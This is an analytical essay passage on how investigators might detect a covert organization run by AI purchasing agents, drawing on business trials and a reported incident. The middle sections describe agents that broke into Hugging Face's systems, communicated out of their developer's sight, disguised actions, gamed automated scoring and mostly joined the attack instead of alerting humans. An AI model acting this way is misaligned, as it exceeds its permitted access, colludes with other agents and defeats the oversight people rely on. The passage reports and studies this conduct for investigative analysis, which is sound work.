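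The provider could then look for payers whose spending on nearly every account falls just below the review limit. If 5 percent of the honest large customers also fit that description, perhaps because their managers set budgets that avoid paperwork, about 20 remain along with the organization. An employee could call all 21 in a few days. If the organization varies its spending, it passes this check, and the provider has to question all 400.

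Some of those calls would be inconclusive. A reseller can truthfully say that its 200 accounts belong to 200 unrelated customers, but the provider could not confirm this without the reseller's records.

### Would AI buyers make mistakes, overcharge or defect?

Karni and Li left leads because people are careless, want money and fall out with one another. An AI system might seem to lack these weaknesses. If it does lack them, most of the causes of such leads could be absent from an AI-run organization.

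The business trials so far don't suggest that AI agents would avoid mistakes that could expose them. The Stockholm agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that none of its dishes used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited memory, which lost past orders once they no longer fit into the text it could process at one time. A supplier who compared the glove order with the café's size would have seen a standard red flag. Luna also lost track of an attendance policy it had written.

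Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper an AI "CEO" to enforce discipline, but both ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. The CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. If several front companies ran on one model, they might all make the same odd purchase or accept the same bad excuse, which would help an analyst link them. A human network whose brokers have different habits doesn't offer that clue.

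These mistakes will probably become rarer, so investigators shouldn't build a method that depends on them. Anthropic's shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks after it got newer models, better tools and a requirement to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

An AI purchasing agent earns no commission, so it has no reason of its own to pad a price or take on a second customer. Its human brokers would still have those motives, and they might find the agent easy to cheat. In Anthropic's trial of an AI shopkeeper, an employee convinced it without any evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for one name for the CEO. The shopkeeper ended up announcing that another employee was the actual CEO. A broker who can deceive a buyer this way can also overcharge it, and so can an undercover agent posing as a broker.

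The organization would need fewer people than a shop does, but it would need some. Anthropic's agents needed a great deal of human support, both to deliver goods and stock shelves and to get out of bad deals. An online business could avoid most of the physical work, but it would still need directors and someone who could pass a bank's identity checks. Any of these people might inform on the organization because they resented being underpaid or wanted a shorter prison sentence.

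It is less certain what they could tell investigators. Tahir could name Khan's middlemen because he dealt with them. The bookkeeping company's director may know only that someone sends him documents and a monthly fee. He might assume the sender is a secretive businessman and tell investigators so. They would then have found the right company but be mistaken about who runs it, though they could still follow its payments.

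### The records agents leave

AI agents that work together also write to each other, often a great deal. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days.

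The agents used the messages to assign work, ask for help and argue over who had broken an agreement. Karni and Humayun Khan put their deal in writing for similar reasons. The researchers could also read about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, a kind of record that no investigator of a human network has. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning that what they were doing was out of bounds, which in a human case would be strong evidence of knowledge.

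Such records probably wouldn't be available in a covert purchasing case, however. OpenAI was running the agents, so it had their transcripts. An organization that ran an open-weight model on rented chips would control its own records and could delete them, and its provider normally wouldn't look at them. The agents at OpenAI were also mostly trying to fool the automated scoring of their test and only rarely considered how to hide from people, while a covert organization would have reason to evade both automated checks and people.

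The volume of agent logs also makes them hard to analyze. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days to analyze the records, and they say their AI assistants made errors that they did not catch for some time. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised. Those they found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. Agent logs are therefore likely to be good evidence against a known suspect but a poor way to identify suspects.

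### Could an AI system be an informant?

If the people around the organization know too little to report it, one of its AI systems might. The Hugging Face incident is the best available test of this, and the result is discouraging. In the transcripts, researchers found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans, and no agent tried to. One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, but over 90 percent of the agents active on the message board during the peak of the attack joined it.

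The agents' reasons for not reporting suggest that some of this could change. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to reach anyone. Some raised concerns on the shared message board, which they treated as the authority. A developer could give its models a standing instruction to report serious wrongdoing and an address to send reports to. The setting was also unusual. Nearly all the agents were copies of two models, and many shared an interest in cheating on tasks they couldn't solve. According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent from another company, with a different task, might be less loyal.

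Monitoring software is more dependable. Andon Labs has a system that compares Luna's behavior with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. But the lab installed it because it wanted to know about violations. A covert organization would have no such system, or would have one that reported only to the organization itself.

The organization's suppliers and banks could use AI systems to compare a new customer with thousands of others and ask follow-up questions at any hour, but these systems may not question buyers closely enough. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a trial of AI models in buying and selling, a Claude model offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, which its user had allowed. The selling agent, apparently also Claude, expressed delight that they were going to another Claude. That sale was harmless, but a sales agent trained to be agreeable may not ask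 why an AI system wants something for itself.

False reports would also be a problem. If 100,000 AI sales agents each handled 1,000 orders a year and wrongly reported one order in 10,000, they would produce 10,000 false reports a year. An agency might have only a few real cases to find among them. People could also trick an agent into reporting a competitor. A report would be useful only if it included the order and payment records, so that an investigator could check it quickly.

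FinCEN's rewards would do nothing to persuade an AI system. Whether it reported a violation would depend more on its developer's training and its owner's instructions. Owners may not want a purchasing assistant that could report them to the government, but they have less reason to object to a sales assistant that reports customers. Reports from AI systems are therefore more likely to come from the organization's suppliers than from inside it.
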